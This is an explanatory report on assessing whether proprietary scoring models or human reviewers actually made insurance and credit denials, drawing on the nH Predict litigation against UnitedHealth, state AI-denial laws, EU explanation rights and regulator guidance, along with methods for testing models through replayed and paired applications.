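In October 2024, the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had denied 10.9 percent of prior authorization requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The denial rate for skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation, rose about ninefold between 2019 and 2022.

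This increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account but is weak evidence that nH Predict caused it. When naviHealth took over the work in 2019, the staff and procedures changed along with the software. The figures also cover requests made before a stay began, while much of the lawsuit concerns decisions to end a stay.

UnitedHealth says naviHealth also reviews requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals but has never used nH Predict for them, which allows a better comparison. If denials rose as quickly for those hospitals as for skilled nursing facilities, the tool probably wasn't the main cause. If they rose much faster for skilled nursing facilities, the plaintiffs' explanation would become more plausible, although the two groups of patients differ in other ways.

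### UnitedHealth's account

The fullest version of the defense is in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It describes a division of labor between care coordinators, who are usually nurses or therapists, and medical directors, who are physicians.

| Staff at naviHealth | Approximate number | May approve care | May deny care | Use of nH Predict, according to UnitedHealth |
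|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care coordinators, prior authorization | 460 | Yes | No | None since May 2023 |
| Care coordinators, continued stays | 1,500 | Yes | No | Planning discharges and helping to set review dates |
| Medical directors | 122 | Yes | Yes | Not relied on for denials |

On this account, a coordinator who can't establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director. The director reviews the patient's clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria to that individual, without relying on nH Predict. New directors receive eight to twelve weeks of training in these reviews. The tool estimates the patient's likely progress, length of stay and needs at home, so that coordinators and families can order equipment or arrange help in time. Coordinators also use it when scheduling reviews of whether the stay is still necessary, but they set the dates using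 their own clinical judgment.

These statements come from sworn declarations by two witnesses for the company, and no court has tested them. They are specific enough to check. For example, access logs showing that directors never opened nH Predict's reports would greatly strengthen the claim that directors don't rely on it. UnitedHealth also says that directors have never relied on the tool to deny prior authorization requests and that coordinators haven't used it for those requests since May 2023. This leaves open whether coordinators used it for them during the years the Senate staff examined.

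The company's records appear to contradict at least one allegation in the complaint. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth refused to authorize inpatient rehabilitation for Frank Chester Perry, but UnitedHealth says naviHealth's file shows the request was approved.

### How a review date can change the outcome

Even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate, nH Predict could affect when coverage ends. Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only while the patient needs daily skilled care and meets other conditions, and a physician can end coverage only on a day when someone reviews the case.

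Suppose a patient recovering from a hip fracture stops needing daily skilled care on day 17. If nH Predict forecasts a stay of 16 days, her coordinator might schedule reviews for days 14 and 17. The physician would approve more care at the first review and end coverage at the second. If the forecast is 24 days, with the same patient, physician and medical criteria, the coordinator might wait until day 22 to schedule a review, and the patient would get five more days of covered care.

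The physician made a real and correct decision. He can truthfully say that he never saw the forecast, and the final record will name only him. But the answer to the score test is yes, because a different forecast would have changed the outcome. The answer to the reviewer test is also yes if coverage would have continued until a physician ended it. The physician and the forecast both helped determine when this patient lost coverage.

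Frequent reviews also create more opportunities for error. If a physician has a 5 percent chance of wrongly ending coverage at each review, and the errors are independent, the chance that a patient wrongly loses coverage over six reviews is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. A short forecast that leads to early and repeated reviews could therefore increase wrongful denials even if physicians are just as careful.

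To test for this, an assessor needs the forecast, the date it appeared, every scheduled and actual review date, and the name of the person who set each date. The assessor can then compare patients with similar conditions but different forecasts. If the first review comes about three days earlier whenever the forecast is three days shorter, the forecast is effectively determining the review dates. If coordinators review everyone weekly, or move the dates when a patient's condition changes, UnitedHealth's description of their clinical judgment is more convincing.

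The assessor should also count the cases that coordinators refer to physicians. A coordinator can't deny care, but she can either approve another week or refer the case to a physician, who can deny it. If she refers patients mainly when they pass the forecast date, the tool is influencing which patients risk denial.

### Staff targets as evidence

A target like the one STAT reported matters because it would apply to the staff who schedule the reviews. One percent of a 20-day forecast is less than five hours, so nobody could realistically meet the target for every patient. It makes more sense as an average. If a coordinator has 50 patients with 20-day forecasts, she could exceed the 1,000-day total by 10 days and still meet the target. She could give one patient all 10 extra days, but then any other patient's longer stay would have to be offset by a shorter one.

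A written target is good evidence of what managers wanted but weaker evidence of what staff did, because they may have ignored it. Meeting the target doesn't prove that staff were pressured either, since an accurate model's forecasts should be close to the average stay without anyone trying to match them.

The distribution of individual stays is more informative. Even with accurate forecasts, many patients would stay several days more or less than predicted. If many stays end on the forecast day and very few continue past it, someone is probably using the forecast as a limit. An assessor should also find out what happened to coordinators who missed the target. The March 2026 discovery order covers performance and pay records for coordinators and medical directors, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

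If managers tightened the target while the model stayed the same, a sudden drop in long stays afterward would be strong evidence that the target influenced coordinators, unless admissions or Medicare's rules changed at the same time.

### What reversals on appeal can prove

The *Lokken* plaintiffs allege that more than 90 percent of the denials patients appeal are reversed. That figure covers only appealed denials, so it is not nH Predict's overall error rate, though it is often repeated as if it were. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case say that roughly 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. Their source is 2021 data on individual plans sold through the government's insurance marketplaces, which does not measure appeal rates among Cigna's own members or in Medicare Advantage.

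If both figures did apply to 100,000 denials, the results would be:

| Group | Calculation | Denials |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 0.2% of 100,000 | 200 |
| Reversed | 90% of 200 | 180 |
| Upheld | 200 − 180 | 20 |
| Never appealed | 100,000 − 200 | 99,800 |

Reviewers on appeal considered 180 denials wrong, but 99,800 denials remain untested. Even if every appeal decision was correct, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18 percent to 99.98 percent.

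The KFF figures on Medicare Advantage prior authorization cited earlier are a better basis. They imply that about 9,560 of every 100,000 denials are reversed on appeal, while 88,300 are never appealed.

A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. Cigna argued in the joint report that its medical directors would overturn a denial if an appeal supplied information showing that the service was necessary. If a doctor adds a missing test result, the original denial may have been reasonable given what was in the file. An assessor should separate reversals based on new evidence from reversals based on the same file. A high rate of reversals on the same file suggests that the first review was careless or used the wrong criteria.

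Reviewing a random sample of denials that nobody appealed can narrow the gap. Suppose independent physicians review 400 of them and find that 40, or 10 percent, were wrong. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so between 7 and 13 percent of all unappealed denials were probably wrong. This review costs far more than quoting a reversal rate, but it measures errors in the denials that a reversal rate leaves out.

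### The insurer's own promise

The legal question in *Lokken* concerns who denied coverage rather than accuracy. On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because the Medicare Act overrides them. To rule on them, he would have had to consider whether patients were entitled to more care under Medicare's rules, a question Congress has largely reserved for a separate appeals system.

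Two contract claims survived because the judge could resolve them by reading UnitedHealth's documents. The plan's benefits booklet, called the "evidence of coverage," states that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The judge said the remaining question was whether the company kept that promise when it allegedly used AI. In June 2025 he confirmed that the contract claims are limited to breaches of the booklet's terms.

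Whether UnitedHealth kept its promise therefore depends on who denied the claims, regardless of whether the denials were medically correct. This limits the use of reversal rates to the plaintiffs and makes review schedules, access logs and staff instructions important evidence.

The wording may help UnitedHealth because "Clinical Services Staff" could include care coordinators. The company might argue that it kept its promise even if a coordinator's use of the forecast affected a decision. Cigna's phrase, "by a Medical Director", is much narrower. The plaintiffs would probably reply that staff don't "make" a decision when they carry out a forecast. Drozd's reasoning about pushing a button supports that reading, but he was interpreting a different plan under a different law, and his ruling doesn't bind the court in Minnesota.

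The proposed class also depends on who denied the claims, because it consists of people who "had benefits denied due to Defendants' use of nH Predict." The plaintiffs therefore need a way to determine the tool's role in many thousands of cases without a separate trial for each. A company-wide rule that tied review dates to forecasts would help them. If coordinators chose the dates individually, UnitedHealth could argue that the cases are too different to decide together.

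The plaintiffs claim overpaid premiums as part of their losses. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members paid for a promised claims-review process that nH Predict replaced. On this theory, a member could have lost money even if a physician would also have denied her claim. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

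On September 1, 2026, a magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add that defense and extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October 14 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The company filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later. A May 2026 order had set a December 31 deadline for the plaintiffs to request class status and an approximate trial-ready date of December 6, 2027. Those dates may change, because the judge also told the parties in September to propose new dates for the other deadlines.

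### What Medicare's end-of-coverage notices reveal

A nursing facility must​ give a patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, generally at least two days before Medicare coverage of the stay ends. The notice states the date coverage will end and explains how to appeal to an independent reviewer, but it doesn't have to explain why the patient no longer qualifies.

The patient gets those reasons in a second document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, but UnitedHealth notes that insurers provide it only if she appeals. A patient who doesn't appeal may therefore never see the facts or the Medicare rule behind the decision. Neither standard form requires the insurer to disclose whether a forecast influenced the date of the review.

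Facilities must deliver the first notice even when the patient agrees she is ready to go home, so it isn't proof of a disputed denial either. UnitedHealth has agreed to give the plaintiffs data on how many of these notices patients received, but dividing that number by the number of stays would overstate the denial rate.

The notices are more useful when an assessor compares their times with the decision log. If a facility received the notice at 9 a.m. and the medical director first opened the file at 2 p.m., someone other than the director had probably already decided to end coverage.

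The director's notes from the time of the decision are better evidence than the detailed explanation, because an insurer writes the explanation after the patient has appealed.

Cigna's separate PxDx letters at least let both sides identify the claims that went through the system. Norwood told Bloomberg Government that neither side in the UnitedHealth case has a comparable disclosure.

### Laws that require a clinician to deny

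Even before Senate Bill 1120, California allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to make denials based on medical necessity. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on that rule. The bill added specific limits on software, and other states have since passed their own laws.

| Law | In force from | Rule for denials based on medical necessity | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|
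| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care; a competent licensed clinician must decide | Clinician's qualifications; documents opened before the decision |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | A reviewer may not use an automated system to make a denial, even in part | Any recommendation the clinician saw |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial | Clinical reasons that don't come from the tool |
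| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each case individually and use independent judgment | Documents opened; results of blind review |

The differences in wording matter when a doctor signs a denial a few seconds after software recommends it. In Nebraska, the insurer could argue that the doctor's approval means AI wasn't the sole basis for the denial. That argument would be much harder to make in Arizona, where the director has to exercise independent judgment. In Texas, the dispute would probably be over whether the software helped make the denial or only identified a claim for the doctor to examine.

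These laws cover fewer patients than their wording suggests. Federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage and for employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. Drozd allowed the California claim against Cigna to continue because ERISA makes an exception for some state laws that regulate insurance.

Medicare Advantage has its own federal rule, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) adopted in April 2023 for coverage from January 1, 2024. Insurers must decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history and her doctors' recommendations. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another appropriate health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. The denials in *Lokken* run from 2022 to March 2024, so most occurred before this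 rule applied.

In February 2024, CMS issued guidance that used an example very close to nH Predict. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but it must assess the patient's condition before ending coverage and can't end it based on the prediction alone. An insurer could comply by having a physician review every chart before a denial, and still let the forecast determine the day of that review.

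## When the model is proprietary

An assessor can usually establish whether a proprietary model decided a case without seeing inside it, though the lender or insurer that bought it may say the vendor's trade secrets make this impossible. The answer depends on how closely outcomes follow the model's outputs, and the firm normally has records of both. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to checking whether the firm's stated reasons are true, because that generally requires access to the model's internals or the ability to query it.

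If a vendor sends a bank a single number for each applicant and reveals nothing about how it was calculated, the bank can still count overrides, measure the jump in approvals at its cutoff and run a blind review, because none of these requires the model's weights. The result of the score test also depends on the bank's rules and underwriters, not on the vendor's formula.

### When secrecy hides who decided

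Some vendors may return only "approve" or "decline." An assessor can still count how often underwriters depart from that answer, but can't compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff without their scores. An assessor who can query the model can partly make up for this by resubmitting a declined application with the income raised in small steps until the answer changes, which gives a rough idea of how close the applicant was to approval.

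A vendor that hosts the whole process may also keep the decision log. The lender might receive only a nightly file of outcomes, with no record of the model's recommendation or of who opened the case. Without the log, the lender can't support a claim that its staff made the decisions. An assessor should check whether the contract entitles the lender to the log and how long the vendor keeps it. In US litigation, a party can subpoena the log from the vendor.

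The vendor's score may also be one input to the lender's own model. The lender's log then shows how outcomes varied with the combined score, but not how much the vendor's score affected that combined score. The lender can measure this by recalculating the combined score with a different vendor score, without needing to know how the vendor produced the original.

An assessor can detect some false reasons without access to the model. The lender should have a copy of the data it sent to the vendor. If it sent only a US credit report, which doesn't include income, and the vendor added no data of its own, "insufficient income" can't have lowered the score. This check can only rule out reasons based on data the vendor didn't have. If the vendor did receive the applicant's credit card utilization, the lender's copy can't show whether utilization lowered her score.

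### Why vendors withhold internals

EU law protects information as a trade secret if people in the field don't generally know it, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily meet these conditions. The vendor may have spent years collecting data and testing variables, and a competitor with the formula could sell the same scores without doing that work.

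A competitor can copy a simple model just by querying it. Suppose a points scorecard asks ten questions with five possible answers each. There are nearly 10 million combinations of answers, but a competitor could work out all their scores with 41 queries, one for a starting applicant and one for each of the 40 answers that applicant didn't give. A vendor therefore has good reason to limit test queries and forbid reverse engineering. A model made of many decision trees is much harder to copy because the effect of one answer depends on the others.

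Vendors also argue that applicants would game a model they understood. This is a more serious problem for some variables than for others. An applicant who starts paying on time to raise her score becomes a better risk, but getting a landline because the model favors people who have one does not make her more likely to repay. The argument is strongest for fraud models, because a fraudster who knows what triggers an alert can avoid it.

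But keeping the formula secret doesn't stop people who can run the model from manipulating its scores. The loan officers at the European bank needed only the cutoff and repeated attempts to get applicants approved by editing their incomes and debts.

A lender may also be willing to explain a model but unable to, because it promised the vendor not to or never received the details. An assessor should read the vendor contract, because it may allow disclosures to regulators or courts that the lender assumes it forbids.

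These are good reasons not to publish a model. They are weaker reasons to withhold it from an examiner or a court's expert who must keep it confidential, and they don't justify withholding the lender's own decision log.

| Party | Can usually obtain | Usually can't obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant in the EU | Her own data; an explanation of an automated decision | The formula; other people's scores |
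| Loan applicant in the US | The reasons for refusal; her credit report; key factors in a credit score | The decision log; the cutoff |
| Litigant in the US | Documents relevant to the claims, sometimes under a confidentiality order | Code that has no bearing on the claims |
| Lender or insurer that bought the model | Outputs; query access; validation reports | Weights; training data |
| US bank examiner | The bank's records, including its checks on the model | Internals the vendor never gave the bank |
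| US state insurance regulator | The insurer's records; rate filings | Vendor documents that neither the insurer nor the vendor will supply |
| EU data protection authority | All the information it needs, including trade secrets | Records the company no longer has |

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The leading ruling on secrecy and credit scores is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer (CK in the judgment) a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The company claimed that its calculation logic and exact data sources were trade secrets, according to the data protection blog datenschutz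 notizen.

The score the company disclosed to CK also indicated very good credit, which didn't fit with the refusal and suggested that the company's information was wrong. One Austrian court held that the company had not explained itself properly, and another had to determine what it should disclose. The second court's expert recommended giving CK her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also recommended a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

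The CJEU instead held that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't comply merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail. It also can't refuse because its model is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

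This makes a refusal easier to understand, but it gives the applicant little help in proving an explanation false. A company could tell her that she would have qualified with two fewer loans, and she couldn't check this without the formula, other people's scores or query access. The word "actually" does at least rule out an explanation that is plausible but inaccurate. If the Austrian court confirms that the assessment behind CK's refusal differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference.

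A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. EU countries can't decide the outcome in advance, so the CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The authority can demand all the information it needs, and its staff have a duty of secrecy, so it can test an explanation against the model's internals even if the applicant never sees them. But the judgment doesn't specify how much weight a trade secret deserves, so two authorities could reach different results about the same model.

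As the SCHUFA cases show, an applicant's right to this explanation can depend on how strongly the lender relied on the score. A lender that says its staff make every decision therefore makes it harder for the applicant to learn how the bureau scored her.

German authorities have fined companies for not adequately explaining automated credit card refusals. In May 2023, the Berlin data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 over one such refusal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement by the Hamburg authority, reports a €492,000 fine against a financial company whose system had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. The company did not adequately answer when they asked why. It accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably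 because the company cooperated and worked to improve its procedures.

Both fines concerned the explanation, so they give little guidance on when a lender may automate a refusal. The Hamburg statement also doesn't describe what the company told its customers, so it is hard to infer how much detail would have been enough. This question may come up again over the credit agency CRIF. The privacy group noyb alleges that people often receive only cursory explanations of CRIF's scores (datenschutz notizen).

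### The March 2026 order in *Lokken*

US litigants obtain internal documents through discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence. They can demand material that is relevant to their claims and proportionate to the needs of the case. A court can limit who sees a trade secret, so secrecy alone doesn't necessarily prevent disclosure.

In a March 9, 2026 order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota determined what UnitedHealth had to disclose about nH Predict.

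| What the plaintiffs wanted | Result | What it could help establish |
|---|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, its goals and its expected benefits | Granted | Whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions |
| Its source code, rules, data and underlying medical guidelines | Refused | How it calculates a forecast |
| Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017 | Granted | What changed when the tool arrived |
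| Policies for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals | Refused | What happened where staff didn't use the tool |
| Performance, pay and discipline records since November 2017 | Granted for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-hospital care | Whether staff had reasons to match the forecast |
| Reviews of nH Predict by the company's AI Review Board | Granted | What the company knew about its use |
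| Projected savings on post-hospital claims from buying naviHealth | Granted | What the company expected to gain |

The court denied the plaintiffs the source code because it was not persuaded that the code was relevant to their contract claims, not because the code was a trade secret. Those claims depend on whether clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, as UnitedHealth's benefits booklet promised. The plaintiffs can try to show that they did not by using policies, staff incentives and training materials, without learning how the tool weights a patient's age or diagnosis.

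One risk is that "rules" can refer both to the rules that calculate the forecast and to any that schedule a review or refer a case to a physician on a certain day. A rule of the second kind would be direct evidence of who decided. UnitedHealth still has to produce documents about the tool's implementation and use, which might describe any such rule. In other cases, an assessor should specifically request every rule that triggers staff action.

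Because the plaintiffs were refused the hospital policies, it is also harder to compare denials at nursing facilities with those at hospitals where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use the tool. The plaintiffs had offered no evidence that the hospitals' practices were relevant. A narrower request for monthly denial counts that explained the comparison might have done better.

A plaintiff who argues that a company's stated reasons are false has a stronger claim to see the model's internals. For example, if a loan applicant alleges that her notice named the wrong factors, the factors in the model and their effects on her score are plainly relevant.

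### Bank examiners and vendor models

From 2011 until 2026, the main US guidance on banks' models was a document that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that the revised guidance of April 17, 2026, replaced it and the OCC and FDIC versions.

The principles in the new guidance still apply to vendor models, even though a vendor may not give a bank its code, data or methodology. The Federal Reserve calls it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking that the model is accurate and suits its purpose. The bank's own staff or an outside party can validate the model. If the vendor customizes the model, the bank should document and justify the adjustments.

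SR 11-7 was firmer than the 2026 guidance and told banks to require vendors to provide evidence about a product's components, design and intended use. Under the 2026 guidance, agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, but not just because a bank departed from the guidance. An examiner who finds that a bank can't verify its vendor's reason codes should therefore cite Regulation B's accuracy requirement.

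Validation reports mainly assess how well a model predicts, so they rarely show who made a decision. They can still prevent readers from misreading the log. A bank may adjust a vendor's score before its underwriters see it, for example by subtracting 15 points for applicants in an industry it considers risky. If the log holds only the vendor's original score, some decisions will look like overrides even though the underwriter followed the recommendation on her screen.

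Federal regulators can also examine some companies that perform services for banks, but they may not have examined a particular scoring vendor. A vendor's large number of regulated customers doesn't prove that a regulator has checked its model.

### Insurance regulators and their questionnaire

Twelve states, including Colorado, have been testing the NAIC's AI questionnaire since March 2026. The version that the NAIC (2026) prepared for public comment in September lets regulators ask for each high-risk model's name, version, vendor, start date and last test date, and whether the insurer can modify the model. These details help an examiner identify the model behind a past decision, which is necessary before testing it.

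The questionnaire also defines three roles for a model. A model automates if no person intervenes, augments if it suggests an answer to a person or advises them, and supports if it provides information without suggesting an action. None of these categories identifies de facto delegation. An insurer whose reviewers accept every recommendation could truthfully answer "augments." An insurer could also describe a forecast of 16 days of nursing care as support, although a reviewer might take it as a suggestion to end coverage on day 16.

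A more revealing question about systems that directly affect consumers is whether a person is involved, whether the volume is high, and whether the insurer reduced its staff when it introduced the system. Suppose an insurer cut its reviewers from 50 to 10 while the number of claims stayed the same. Unless the system took over most of the claims or the reviewers previously had little to do, each claim probably gets much less attention, and the examiner should check the review times.

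Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told the NAIC's working group in August 2026 that the most consistent answer he gets about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. He hears this mostly in conversation and has not seen much documentation. He suggested that a company should be able to show an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. This is a sensible minimum, but the example could be the only one in a thousand cases, so an examiner should also ask for the override rate.

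Imsirovic added that insurers can find it much harder to get testing rights and notice of important updates from vendors. An insurer with neither may not know that its model has changed. According to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026), insurers' answers to the questionnaire should stay confidential because states plan to request them under their examination powers. The NAIC aimed to adopt a final version of the questionnaire at its fall 2026 meeting, so an examiner should check which version is current.

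### Direct access to insurers' vendors

The NAIC is also working on rules for the vendors themselves. Regulators from Colorado and four other states wrote the first draft, according to NAIC minutes (2025). That December 2025 draft applied to vendors of data and models for any insurance function that directly affects consumers. It relied on vendor registration, access for regulators and model filings at each state's discretion (NAIC, 2025).

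Writing for the life insurers' trade association, Gyger and Bayerle (2026) argued in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* that a compulsory framework was unnecessary because the NAIC's bulletin on AI already gives guidance on third-party systems. They have a point about responsibility, since the insurer has to comply with the law whoever built its model, but an insurer can't hand over documents that its vendor won't give it.

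By July 2026, the proposal had narrowed. The NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) would apply first to pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, such as car and home cover. Registration would be voluntary, and registered vendors would commit to answering regulators' requests within set times and would report material changes to their models. They should also provide documents such as test results, change logs and audit trails on request.

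Under the draft, a regulator may ban insurers in its state from using a vendor's model for these products if the vendor withholds requested information. This gives vendors a stronger incentive to cooperate than registration does. To reassure vendors, the NAIC would share information they designate as confidential only with states that have the authority to keep it confidential.

This first phase would not cover claims tools such as PxDx and nH Predict. To learn how they work, an examiner still has to ask the insurer, so the insurer's contract with its vendor matters a great deal.

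Colorado and New York already have rules that help. Colorado requires some insurers to keep a version-controlled inventory of the outside consumer data and related models they use, and an assessor can use it to identify the right model version. The rule has applied to life insurers since 2023 and to private car insurers and health plans since October 2025. New York's Department of Financial Services told insurers in a July 2024 circular letter that a vendor's proprietary process does not excuse vague reasons for an adverse underwriting or pricing decision. An assessor there can cite the letter when an insurer says its vendor won't explain a score.

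### Testing a model without its internals

An assessor with query access should usually start by replaying logged cases, which means resubmitting the stored inputs to the model version that was in use and comparing the new scores with those in the log. Suppose 488 of 500 replayed scores match and the other 12 all date from after June 3. The vendor may have updated the model that day without telling the bank. If the mismatches were scattered throughout the year, errors in the stored data would be a more likely cause.

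The replay should use the archived credit report, because a new one would contain months of later activity. It should also run in a test system, since a live query could add an inquiry to the applicant's credit record. It is also useful to replay the data from the original application form. If the applicant scored below the cutoff on that data but passed on the final entries, someone's edits changed the outcome.

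Changing one input at a time tests only the model, by showing how its score responds. The assessor raises or lowers one value, keeps the rest of the application the same and records the new score.

Paired applications can test the whole process, including the underwriters. An assessor prepares two files that differ in one respect and sends them to different underwriters. Suppose the files in each of 100 pairs differ only by $400 in card debt, which gives them scores of 658 and 661 at a bank whose cutoff for recommending approval is 660. Underwriters approve only the higher-scoring file in 30 pairs and only the lower-scoring one in 6. If neither the debt nor the recommendation mattered, the higher-scoring file would be the one approved in about 18 of these 36 pairs, give or take 6. A $400 difference in debt is unlikely to change a careful underwriter's view of so many applicants, so the recommendation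 probably influenced the decisions.

This version of the score test requires neither access to the model's internals nor a false score. Outsiders have less freedom to use it because knowingly making a false statement on a loan application to a US bank can be a federal crime. They should get the bank's agreement first.

The last method is to fit a simpler model to the proprietary model's inputs and outputs. A short decision tree might show, for example, that the vendor's model declines nearly everyone with a recent default and credit utilization above 70 percent. The assessor should then measure how often the simpler model gives the same answer on cases it wasn't fitted to.

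A high match rate can be misleading. Suppose the simpler model matches all 9,000 recommendations for applicants far from the cutoff but only 500 of the 1,000 near it. It matches 95 percent overall but does no better than chance for the applicants whose cases are most in doubt. The simpler model may also use a variable that the vendor's model ignores, because correlated variables can produce similar answers. An assessor should therefore use the simpler model to find patterns worth testing with direct queries, never as proof of the reasons for a refusal.

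### Checking one stated reason

Suppose a bank declines an applicant who scored 612 when the cutoff is 640. Her notice lists two reasons, high utilization and too many recent inquiries. She owes $8,200 on cards with a total limit of $10,000, so her utilization is 82 percent. An assessor runs her file through the model again, gets the same score, and then improves one factor at a time.

| Version of her application | Score | Passes? |
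|---|---|---|
| As logged | 612 | No |
| Balance cut to $3,000, utilization to 30 percent | 649 | Yes |
| Inquiries cut from five to one | 621 | No |
| Oldest account aged from two years to ten | 655 | Yes |

She would have qualified with a lower card balance, which supports the notice on utilization. The result for inquiries doesn't rule them out as a reason, because a factor can be one of the main reasons for a low score without being enough to change the outcome by itself.

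Increasing the age of her oldest account added more points than improving either factor on the notice, so the bank may have left out a principal reason. But the assessor chose ten years, and a smaller increase might have added very little. A fairer test would improve each factor to the average for the comparison group that the bank uses to select its reasons.

Linked factors can also mislead the assessor. If the assessor changed only the utilization field to 30 percent and left the balance at $8,200 and the limit at $10,000, the three values would be inconsistent. The score might rise to just 628 because the balance was still lowering it, and the assessor could wrongly conclude that utilization didn't cause the refusal. Changing the balance and utilization together keeps the values consistent, but the assessor then can't tell which of them added the points.

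A change in the model version is easier to miss. Suppose the vendor updated the model after the refusal, and the assessor did not replay her original application. The new version scores her at 645 with the lower balance, 33 points above the logged 612, which appears to confirm the stated reason. But the new version would have scored her original application at 626. The lower balance therefore added only 19 points, which would have raised her old score to 631, still below the cutoff.

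The assessor should either ask the vendor to run the old version or test only decisions that the current version scored. If the vendor has deleted the old version, the assessor may be unable to verify why this applicant scored 612. The bank's log could still show whether an underwriter opened her file before the bank declined her.
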